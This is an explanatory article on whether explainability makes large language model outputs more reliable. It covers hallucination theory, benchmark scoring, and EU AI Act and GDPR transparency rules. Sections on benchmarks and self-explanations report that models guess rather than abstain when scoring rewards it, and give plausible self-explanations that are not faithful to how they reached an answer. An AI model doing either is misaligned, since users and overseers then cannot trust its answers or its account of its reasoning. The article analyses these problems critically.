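# Explainability of large language model outputs and whether it makes them more reliable

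## What explaining an output means, and what makes it reliable

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers are fluent whether or not they are true, so a reader usually cannot tell a false answer by its wording.

Explainability is the degree to which someone can get understandable reasons for a particular output. Reliability is how often outputs are correct, and how well the model flags or withholds incorrect ones. An explanation can improve reliability only if a person or a piece of software uses it, although a good deal of law and research is based on the assumption that more explainability brings more reliability. How an explanation can be used depends partly on how the errors arise.

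### From one token to the next

A model handles text as tokens, chunks that are often whole words and sometimes fragments: the name DEEPSEEK may reach it as D/EEP/SEE/K. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, until the answer ends. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

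$$\hat{p}(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_i \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

These probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer fits the model to a vast collection of text so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next in the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the statements in this collection are not labeled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model further, partly using human ratings of its answers, so that it works as an assistant and makes fewer errors.

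No step in the basic loop checks a claim against the world. If the text so far is "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a date naturally comes next, so the model may well produce a grammatical sentence with a date in it even if his birthday was nowhere in the training text. Larger models make fewer spelling and grammar errors because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur millions of times, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's analogy is a program that sorts pet photographs. It can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

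### Hallucination and its kinds

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word in the prompt has only one. A summary that gives the wrong end date for a contract is the same kind of error. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as a made-up birthday does.

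Anyone with both the contract and the summary can find the wrong date by comparing them, but finding a false claim about the world requires outside evidence, which may be hard to get for the obscure facts that models get wrong.

Asking a question several times can also expose some hallucinations, because the answers differ. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates in three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Researchers often call this confabulation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as answering without sufficient knowledge, so that responses are arbitrary or inconsistent between attempts. Repeating the question doesn't expose a misconception that the model gives every time.

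### Why training leaves errors behind

It would be natural to blame errors in the training text. They do contribute, but errors would arise without them, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version of the argument. Their proof turns text generation into a yes-or-no problem. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and use the model to sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. Then

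$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their frequency in the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since each person has 364 wrong dates. So if a model sorts right birthdays from wrong ones no better than chance, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is about one half, and nearly all the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

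For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, as a rule of thumb, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The rule also predicts few errors in references to books and articles, because authors and publishers repeat them widely, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and his co-authors suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. If so, the counting rule explains only part of the problem.

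Sources disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable, but less than they seem to. The title of an earlier paper in this line, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), suggests that it is, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate. OpenAI denies that it is inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates but is useless, so any guarantee must concern models that answer a broad range of questions. The 2023 result also concerns calibrated models, roughly those whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text they learned from. Post-training can move a model away from that match and towards abstaining, but it still needs to be explained why it has not moved models further.

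### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how the field scores its models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance of being right were only 1%.

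Now let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, with "I don't know" still worth 0. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ should answer only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying through by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2; the journal version has 3.) The 20% guess now has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points. At 75% confidence, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of 0. At 90%, answering has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

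Which of two OpenAI models ranks higher depends on how errors are scored. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is two points ahead. If each error subtracts one point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and his co-authors examined for the preprint, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

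Their journal version adds an experiment that tests Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The researchers tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, with accuracy falling from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers wrote the scoring rule into each question, all four models scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty they tried.

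This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalize caution, but weaker evidence that such scores are why models hallucinate, since nobody observed a developer rejecting a fix on these grounds. Better incentives at test time were also not enough. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for errors, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always abstained. Either training had already made the models too ready to answer, or they are bad at estimating their chances of being correct. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users don't normally state a penalty for errors.

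### How common hallucination is in 2026

No single number measures how reliable a model's outputs are, because tests count different things. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* finds no widely accepted metric or dataset that captures all aspects of hallucination. Even within one test, the choice of denominator can greatly change the result.

The best current example is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluation company. Its lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company calculates this rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The 4% therefore means that when Gemini 4 Carbon failed to give the right answer, it nearly always refused or answered partially instead of giving a wrong one. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2%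 Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) wrongly describes the figure as a rate "on factual questions".

Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, has the best overall score on the same test, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. On the company's definition, its hallucination rate is about 57%, because it answered wrongly on 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it did not get right.

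Which of the two models is more reliable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. By Voss's account, Gemini 4 Carbon gets at least 45% of the questions right. If so, at most about 2.3% of all its answers were wrong. With a penalty of one point per error, Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of nine points, which corresponds to $t = 0.9$, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29 per hundred questions and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 24. Someone brainstorming should therefore prefer Claude Fable 5.2, and someone checking a drug dose should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

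Models that know more are also not always less likely to answer when they don't know. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67.2% accuracy on an older version of the test, the highest Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded at the time. But when it didn't get a question right, it had still given an answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. These two changes offset each other, so the models' overall scores were level.

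Error rates are lower when the model has the source in front of it. Voss reports that a July 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara had GPT-5.4 at 7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 3.3% for simple summaries. Rates are far higher when the question contains a false premise. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests involving things that do not exist. Models went along with an imaginary package for npm, the main library of JavaScript code, on 94% of prompts, and with an imaginary Java function on 33%. The largest models did better, but still went along with them on 87% and 15% of prompts, respectively. Users do not normally ask for imaginary packages, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday error rates, but they show that a false premise can mislead even large models.

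### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton says in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that many official definitions of transparency, interpretability and explainability are inconsistent and that none is widely accepted. It defines interpretability as how understandable and helpful an output is to its intended user. Computer scientists have traditionally used the word to mean how far a person can understand a model's inner workings without extra processing, according to *Explainability of Large Language Models* by Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025). A clear and well-organised falsehood is therefore highly interpretable under Debevoise's definition, but its clarity has no bearing on interpretability in the computer scientists' sense.

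Transparency, interpretability and explainability provide different things. Transparency is the disclosure of information about an AI system to users, affected people, business customers, regulators or the public. (Debevoise uses the word more narrowly, for telling people that they are dealing with AI.) Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation, including the methods used. Explainability is whether someone can get understandable reasons for a single output. A provider can be very transparent about its training data and test scores and still not know why its model gave the wrong year in one answer.

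Debevoise also argues that people expect too much explanation from AI. A rejected mortgage applicant in the United States has a legal right to the main reasons, not to the exact weight of every factor, which no loan officer could supply anyway. This is a fair point about contesting decisions, because the applicant can read the stated reasons and notice that the debt figure is wrong. It applies less well to factual answers. A user who gets a false birthday from a model has no records of their own to check it against, so they need either outside evidence or some sign of how the model arrived at the date.

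### Faithful and plausible explanations

The easiest way to get such a sign is to ask the model. A model's account of its own answer is called a self-explanation. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) judge self-explanations by whether they are faithful and whether they are plausible. A faithful explanation describes what caused the output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

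An explanation can meet either standard without the other. A model might give a wrong answer and faithfully report the poor reasoning behind it, which would help the reader spot the flaws. Or it might give a wrong answer and a convincing justification that had nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues think self-explanations are prone to this second problem. The model writes its reasons by the same process that produced the answer, with no access to a record of its own computation, and developers train it to sound coherent and helpful. Debevoise thinks a model's account of itself "almost certainly won't be accurate". Both arguments are based on how models work and give grounds for suspicion, but only experiments can show how often the stated reasons are inaccurate.

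How much faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is used for. Herrewijnen and her co-authors write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", yet they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh. These two positions are slightly in tension. If a model's reasons mention a document that the reader can open, the document may settle whether the answer is right, even if it played no part in producing the answer. But an engineer who wants to fix the cause of an error needs a faithful explanation, because with a false one they would fix the wrong thing.

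### Five explanations of one answer

Kalai is well known in his field but obscure outside it, which makes him a good test case. When he and his co-authors asked three models in May 2025 for the title of his doctoral dissertation, all three got it wrong. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002 instead of 2001. A user who wanted that answer explained might get any of five quite different kinds of explanation. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

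| Kind of explanation | What it might look like here | What it offers on this title |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that errors occur | A line under the chat window warning of mistakes | Nothing specific; the same line appears under correct answers |
| Cited sources | A link to a university library's catalogue | Outside evidence, if the link works and the reader opens it |
| The model's own reasons | "The title fits his research on learning theory" | A plausible account, faithful or not |
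| Readout of activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text | A low score from a program that looks for signs of falsehood in them | A possible warning about this answer, if the score tracks truth |
| The provider's documentation | A report of the model's error rate on factual questions | How often such answers fail, but not whether this one did |

Debates about explainability often treat these as the same thing. A law that requires documentation does not give the user a reason to doubt this particular title, and a readout that correctly flags the title may make sense only to an engineer.

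### Four routes from explanation to reliability

An explanation can make output more reliable only by changing what somebody or something does. There are four main ways this could happen.

Explanations can help developers find faults in opaque systems and correct them step by step, according to Atakishiyev and colleagues. In the dissertation example, a readout might show that the model had assembled a plausible title from Kalai's research topics, and the developer could then train it to abstain in such cases. The explanation must be faithful, and the repair must work beyond the example that prompted it, since correcting one title doesn't help someone who asks about another researcher.

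Software can catch the error after the model has produced an answer and before the user sees it. A program might block answers with a bad internal score, or check whether the cited page contains the title. This can work without a human understanding anything. The two-answer safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment caught errors without any explanation, but it also discarded some correct answers.

The user can reject the answer. For this, the explanation has to be understandable and has to help the user accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones, which is called appropriate reliance. A warning that makes people doubt every answer equally will lead them to reject true titles along with false ones. A plausible explanation can be harmful here, because a convincing reason for a false title makes the user less likely to look it up.

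Finally, legal pressure can change the provider's incentives. If a regulator, a court or a business customer can use documentation or a complaint to hold the provider responsible, errors start to cost the provider money. Like the penalty for wrong answers in the scoring rule, this can make declining to answer the better choice. The provider can respond by building a model that makes fewer errors or one that declines more questions. If the law requires only disclosure, the provider can also publish the error rate and leave the model unchanged.

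## The view that making providers disclose more will make output more reliable

Supporters of disclosure laws rely on the possibility that a provider may lose customers if it publishes a bad error rate and leaves the model unchanged. They want accountability transparency, which is disclosure to regulators, auditors, business customers or the public so that these groups can hold a provider responsible for its system as a whole.

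Suppose a law firm is choosing between two research tools. Both write fluently, so a demonstration won't show which one produces more fake court cases, and the firm will probably choose on price. A provider that spent a year reducing errors can't charge extra for it. Economists call this the lemons problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, owners of good cars can't get a fair price and stop selling. An error rate that buyers trusted would let the provider of the better tool earn more. Test records can also help after a false answer harms a client. An auditor with access to them can find out whether the provider knew about the fault, which helps a court divide the blame between the provider and the firm.

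Disclosure could make output more reliable even if nobody knows why the model gave a particular answer. This is an advantage while researchers only partly understand how models work internally.

A disclosure law could help even though Artificial Analysis already publishes error rates without one. Its figures are for models answering general questions, and a law firm needs to know how often a finished product, with its own search engine and database, gets case law wrong. Providers also have internal test results that outsiders never see, and customers can hold a provider to a figure it has declared itself.

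Still, the argument holds only if the disclosed information is about false output and reaches someone who can understand it, compare it with a rival provider's and penalize the provider for a bad result. Most of the disclosure duties in the European Union's AI Act do not meet these conditions.

### The Act's duties and dates

The Act puts most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use it. Its definition of a deployer, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a drug dose is therefore not entitled to the information that deployers get.

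The European Union changed the timetable with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Lawmakers explain in the preamble that technical standards and national supervision were running late, which made compliance a heavier burden than they had expected. The amended dates below come from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 113*.

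| Duty | Who gets the information | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15: instructions and declared accuracy for high-risk systems | Deployers | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| Article 50: notice of AI and marking of its output | People who use the system or see its output; software that reads the marks | Since 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking |
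| Article 53: documentation of general-purpose models | Companies that build on the model; authorities on request; the public, for a summary of training content | Since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Article 55: extra duties for models with systemic risk | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | Same dates as Article 53 |

The duties for general-purpose models have applied for more than a year, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

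### Declared accuracy

Articles 13 and 15 deal most directly with false output. In the European Commission's text, *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. *Article 13* adds that these instructions must cover known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. For example, a company that sells schools an essay-grading tool will have to tell them if it knows the tool makes more mistakes on essays by non-native speakers.

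A school could then compare declared levels before buying, which would put pressure on providers. The information could also help users reject wrong output, because a teacher who knows where the tool is weak can grade those essays by hand. But the teacher has to understand the figures, and the Omnibus weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

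Article 13 also requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the features that provide information to help explain that output. The school therefore learns which explanation features the tool has, but it isn't guaranteed a faithful explanation of any particular grade. Article 13 gives the student no rights, so the student would have to rely on individual rights elsewhere, such as those in Article 86 and in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

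The biggest gap is that neither article sets a minimum level of accuracy or chooses a metric. The Commission only has to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, each provider can pick the measure that makes its product look best.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Two invented models that answer the same 100 questions show how much this matters. The last column shows Model B's results if its provider trains it to guess whenever it would have declined to answer, and one guess in five is right.

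| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B | Model B with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Wrong | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| No answer | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Share of the answers given that are right | 74% | 93% | 75% |

If accuracy means the share of all questions that the model gets right, both providers can truthfully declare 70%. But a customer would have very different experiences with the two. Let a wrong answer cost the customer $c$ and a missing answer cost $a$. The difference in total cost is

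$$(25c + 5a) - (5c + 25a) = 20(c - a)$$

so Model B is the better choice whenever a wrong answer costs more than no answer. Say a lawyer needs 20 minutes to look something up when the model declines, and loses two hours to each wrong answer. Model A then costs about 52 hours per hundred questions, and Model B about 18.

Guessing would raise Model B's declared accuracy from 70% to 75%, but it would also raise the lawyer's hours from 18 to 50. A duty to declare accuracy alone would therefore reward the provider for making the product worse, much as accuracy benchmarks reward guessing. If providers declared only the rate of wrong answers, a model that never answered would get a perfect score. Buyers need the shares of both right and wrong answers, from which they can work out the share of questions left unanswered. Article 15 allows for this by using the plural "metrics", but doesn't require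 it.

### When a chatbot or legal research tool is high-risk

Most chatbot providers won't have to declare even the 70%. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, so a high rate of false answers doesn't make it high-risk. A system can qualify if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or if it is used in one of the fields listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples.

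Annex III also covers the administration of justice, including systems intended to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law. A legal research tool built for courts is therefore normally high-risk, but the same tool sold to law firms for their own research normally isn't, even though a case it invents may also end up before a judge. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

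The provider has considerable control over the classification, because the Act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. A chatbot offered for general help is therefore not high-risk just because a recruiter asks it about a candidate. But if an employer sets up the same chatbot to screen all its applicants, Article 25 can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow.

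Private companies with high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will have to comply only if they significantly change the design. A grading tool that goes on sale in 2026 could therefore stay outside Articles 13 and 15 for years. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

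Ordinary chatbot users are most likely to notice Article 50, which applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* explains that providers must make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

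Article 50 does not require an error rate or an explanation of any answer. When GPT-4o gave the wrong title for Kalai's dissertation, a notice that the user was talking to an AI and a hidden mark in the text would have satisfied these rules, just as they would have for the right title. The word "reliable" in the article describes the marking technology, not the answers. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), but a provider can't be fined under them merely because a properly marked answer is false.

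Lawmakers had problems other than hallucination in mind, so it would be unfair to call disclosure duties a failed remedy for it. The European Commission describes the risks as large-scale misinformation and manipulation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, define the scope of these duties.

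Article 50 might still reduce errors indirectly. A notice may make some users more careful, although it doesn't help them choose which answers to check. A search tool could use the marks to exclude AI-generated pages from its sources, so that a model doesn't repeat another model's false statements, but this would exclude accurate pages too. The most promising effect comes from an exception that lets publishers leave AI-generated text on public matters unlabeled if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This gives a newspaper that wants to avoid the label a reason to have an editor review the text. The editor may catch mistakes, although Article 50 doesn't specify what the editor must check.

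### Documentation of general-purpose models

A legal research tool usually runs on another company's general-purpose model. The tool's maker, known as a downstream provider, is entitled to information from that company. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, this information must provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A tendency to invent court cases is surely a limitation, but the minimum list in the Commission's text of *Annex XII* does not include accuracy or error rates. It covers items such as the model's architecture, its licence, the maximum size of its inputs and the origin of its training data.

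It is less clear what providers must disclose to regulators. Article 53 includes the results of the model's evaluation in the technical documentation that authorities can request, but the minimum contents listed in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XI* include those results only for models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, contains a form for recording the required information. The form has fields for the energy used in training, to two significant figures, and for a description of the training process, with a recommended length of 400 words, but it has no field for an error rate. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, so a regulator could still argue that Article 53 requires more.

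Article 53 lets the Commission set measurement methods, particularly for computing resources and energy use, so that authorities get "comparable and verifiable documentation".

A downstream provider may learn more by asking, since companies that sign the code promise to supply additional information that downstream providers need to understand the relevant capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The maker of a legal research tool could ask how often the model invents cases. If the rate is high, it could choose another model, which would put pressure on the provider, or add software that checks every citation against a database. Such requests are the most plausible way for Article 53 to reduce false output, but the provider can protect its trade secrets and may never have measured the rate.

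The law firm that buys the finished tool has no such right to documentation from the model's provider. Authorities and downstream providers must keep the documentation confidential, and the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing it. The public is entitled to a summary of the training content but can't learn from it how often the model is wrong.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Anyone can download such a model and measure its error rate on their own questions, which partly makes up for the missing documentation.

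### Models with systemic risk

The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of models that pose a systemic risk, which means a risk of serious, large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to evaluate their models, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

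The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, another part of the code of practice, lists a tendency to "hallucinate", a "lack of performance reliability" and a lack of explainability among the possible sources of systemic risk. But the only risks signatories must always assess are four that CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but hallucination matters there only if it could contribute to harm on a very large scale. Frequent errors such as wrong birthdays and invented court cases probably wouldn't count.

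The rules on incidents come closer to requiring an explanation of a false answer. If a model's medical advice leads to someone's death, a signatory must send an initial report within ten days of learning that its model was involved. It must later add a root cause analysis, describing the outputs that led to the death and what contributed to them, including the inputs. None of the other duties discussed here requires a provider to investigate why a model produced a particular output. The analysis could help engineers find the fault and would give regulators evidence, although under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. An invented case in a lawyer's brief would rarely require a report, because the rules cover serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

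Customers will see little of this material. Signatories have to publish summaries of their risk reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The detailed evaluation results go to the AI Office on request.

### American state law and voluntary audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed into law in September 2025, resembles Article 55 more than Article 15. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It gives the public more information than the EU's rules for the same kind of model do, but it doesn't require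 developers to publish an error rate for ordinary questions.

AI companies in the United States also made voluntary commitments to outside auditing in 2026. Auditors could check whether the figures companies publish are true. But an audit helps with false answers only if it covers error rates, and an audit of a company's safety procedures doesn't have to cover them.

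## The view that each person should have a right to know and to correct

Better disclosure of error rates would have done little for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. A provider could truthfully say that its model is right about 99% of people, but that wouldn't help someone in the other 1%.

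noyb, a Vienna nonprofit that brings data-protection cases, wants people like Holmen to have enforceable rights of their own. This is individual-rights transparency: information, explanation or correction that one affected person can demand about their own data or case.

The argument for this right starts with the fact that people can easily spot errors about themselves. Kalai would have recognised all three of DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays at once, whereas a stranger would have to look the date up and has little reason to. For private people, there may be nothing to look up. Holmen knows the facts about his family, which no benchmark contains. He also has the strongest reason to act, since he suffers if a neighbour or an employer believes the story.

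noyb doesn't think a good average excuses a false murder conviction. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf argues in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) that companies must not use a system to generate data about individuals if its results can't be accurate and transparent. Mistakes in homework help may be tolerable, in noyb's view, but mistakes about people are not. So the demand is for accuracy about each person, and any improvement in the model's general reliability would be a side effect.

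### One wrong birth date under the GDPR

These rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It puts most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. noyb treats OpenAI as the controller for the consumer version of ChatGPT.

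In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data-protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. The table shows what he achieved by using each right.

| GDPR provision | What a person can demand | What it did about the wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy, and Article 16, rectification | That the controller take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay | OpenAI refused, saying that it could not correct the date |
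| Article 15, access | A copy of the data, with its sources and recipients | By noyb's account, OpenAI disclosed none of this before the complaint, and its reply in June 2024 still looked incomplete |
| Article 15(1)(h), access to the reasoning | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions | Probably nothing, because nobody had made a decision about Schrems |
| Article 22, automated decisions | Protection from significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Nothing, for the same reason |

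OpenAI said it could block the date only by blocking everything about Schrems, which it argued would violate the public's right to information about a public figure (Christakis, 2024, *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*).

The complaint has moved slowly. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, records that the Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement in May 2024 and concluded in September that it could not decide the case alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and the log still listed it as pending late that year. Holmen's complaint, which noyb filed in Norway on 20 March 2025, also went to the Irish commission. It was still pending in November 2026, and the last entry in noyb's log for it dates from June 2025.

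The law may change before either case ends. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that lawmakers were still negotiating separate amendments to the GDPR when they finished amending the AI Act in summer 2026.

### What the Court of Justice requires of an explanation

The last two rows of the table matter when someone uses a model's output to make a decision about a person. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted both provisions in cases about credit scores.

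In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could hold no one to Article 22, because the bank could say that a human had decided and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. The same reasoning could cover an employer who has a chatbot rank applicants and nearly always follows the ranking, even if a member of staff sends the rejections. This is a natural inference, but the case itself concerned statistical scores.

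*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) began when a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests. Loredan writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* that the judgment "arguably confirmed" a right to explanation, which scholars had disputed for years.

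The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. If a language model rejects a job applicant, asking the model for its reasons may produce only a plausible account. The employer could instead follow the Court's suggestion about different data by changing one fact in the application, such as a two-year gap in employment, and running it again. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the employer would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each led to a rejection. The applicant would learn whether the gap made a difference, and nobody would need to understand the model's internal computation. If the gap was an error in the file, the applicant could have it corrected.

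### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated. Under Article 86, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that based a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

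A student who fails a course because of an AI-graded essay could therefore ask the school what part the grading tool played, even if a teacher approved the grade. The student couldn't ask the tool's provider, and Article 86 doesn't require anyone to change a wrong grade.

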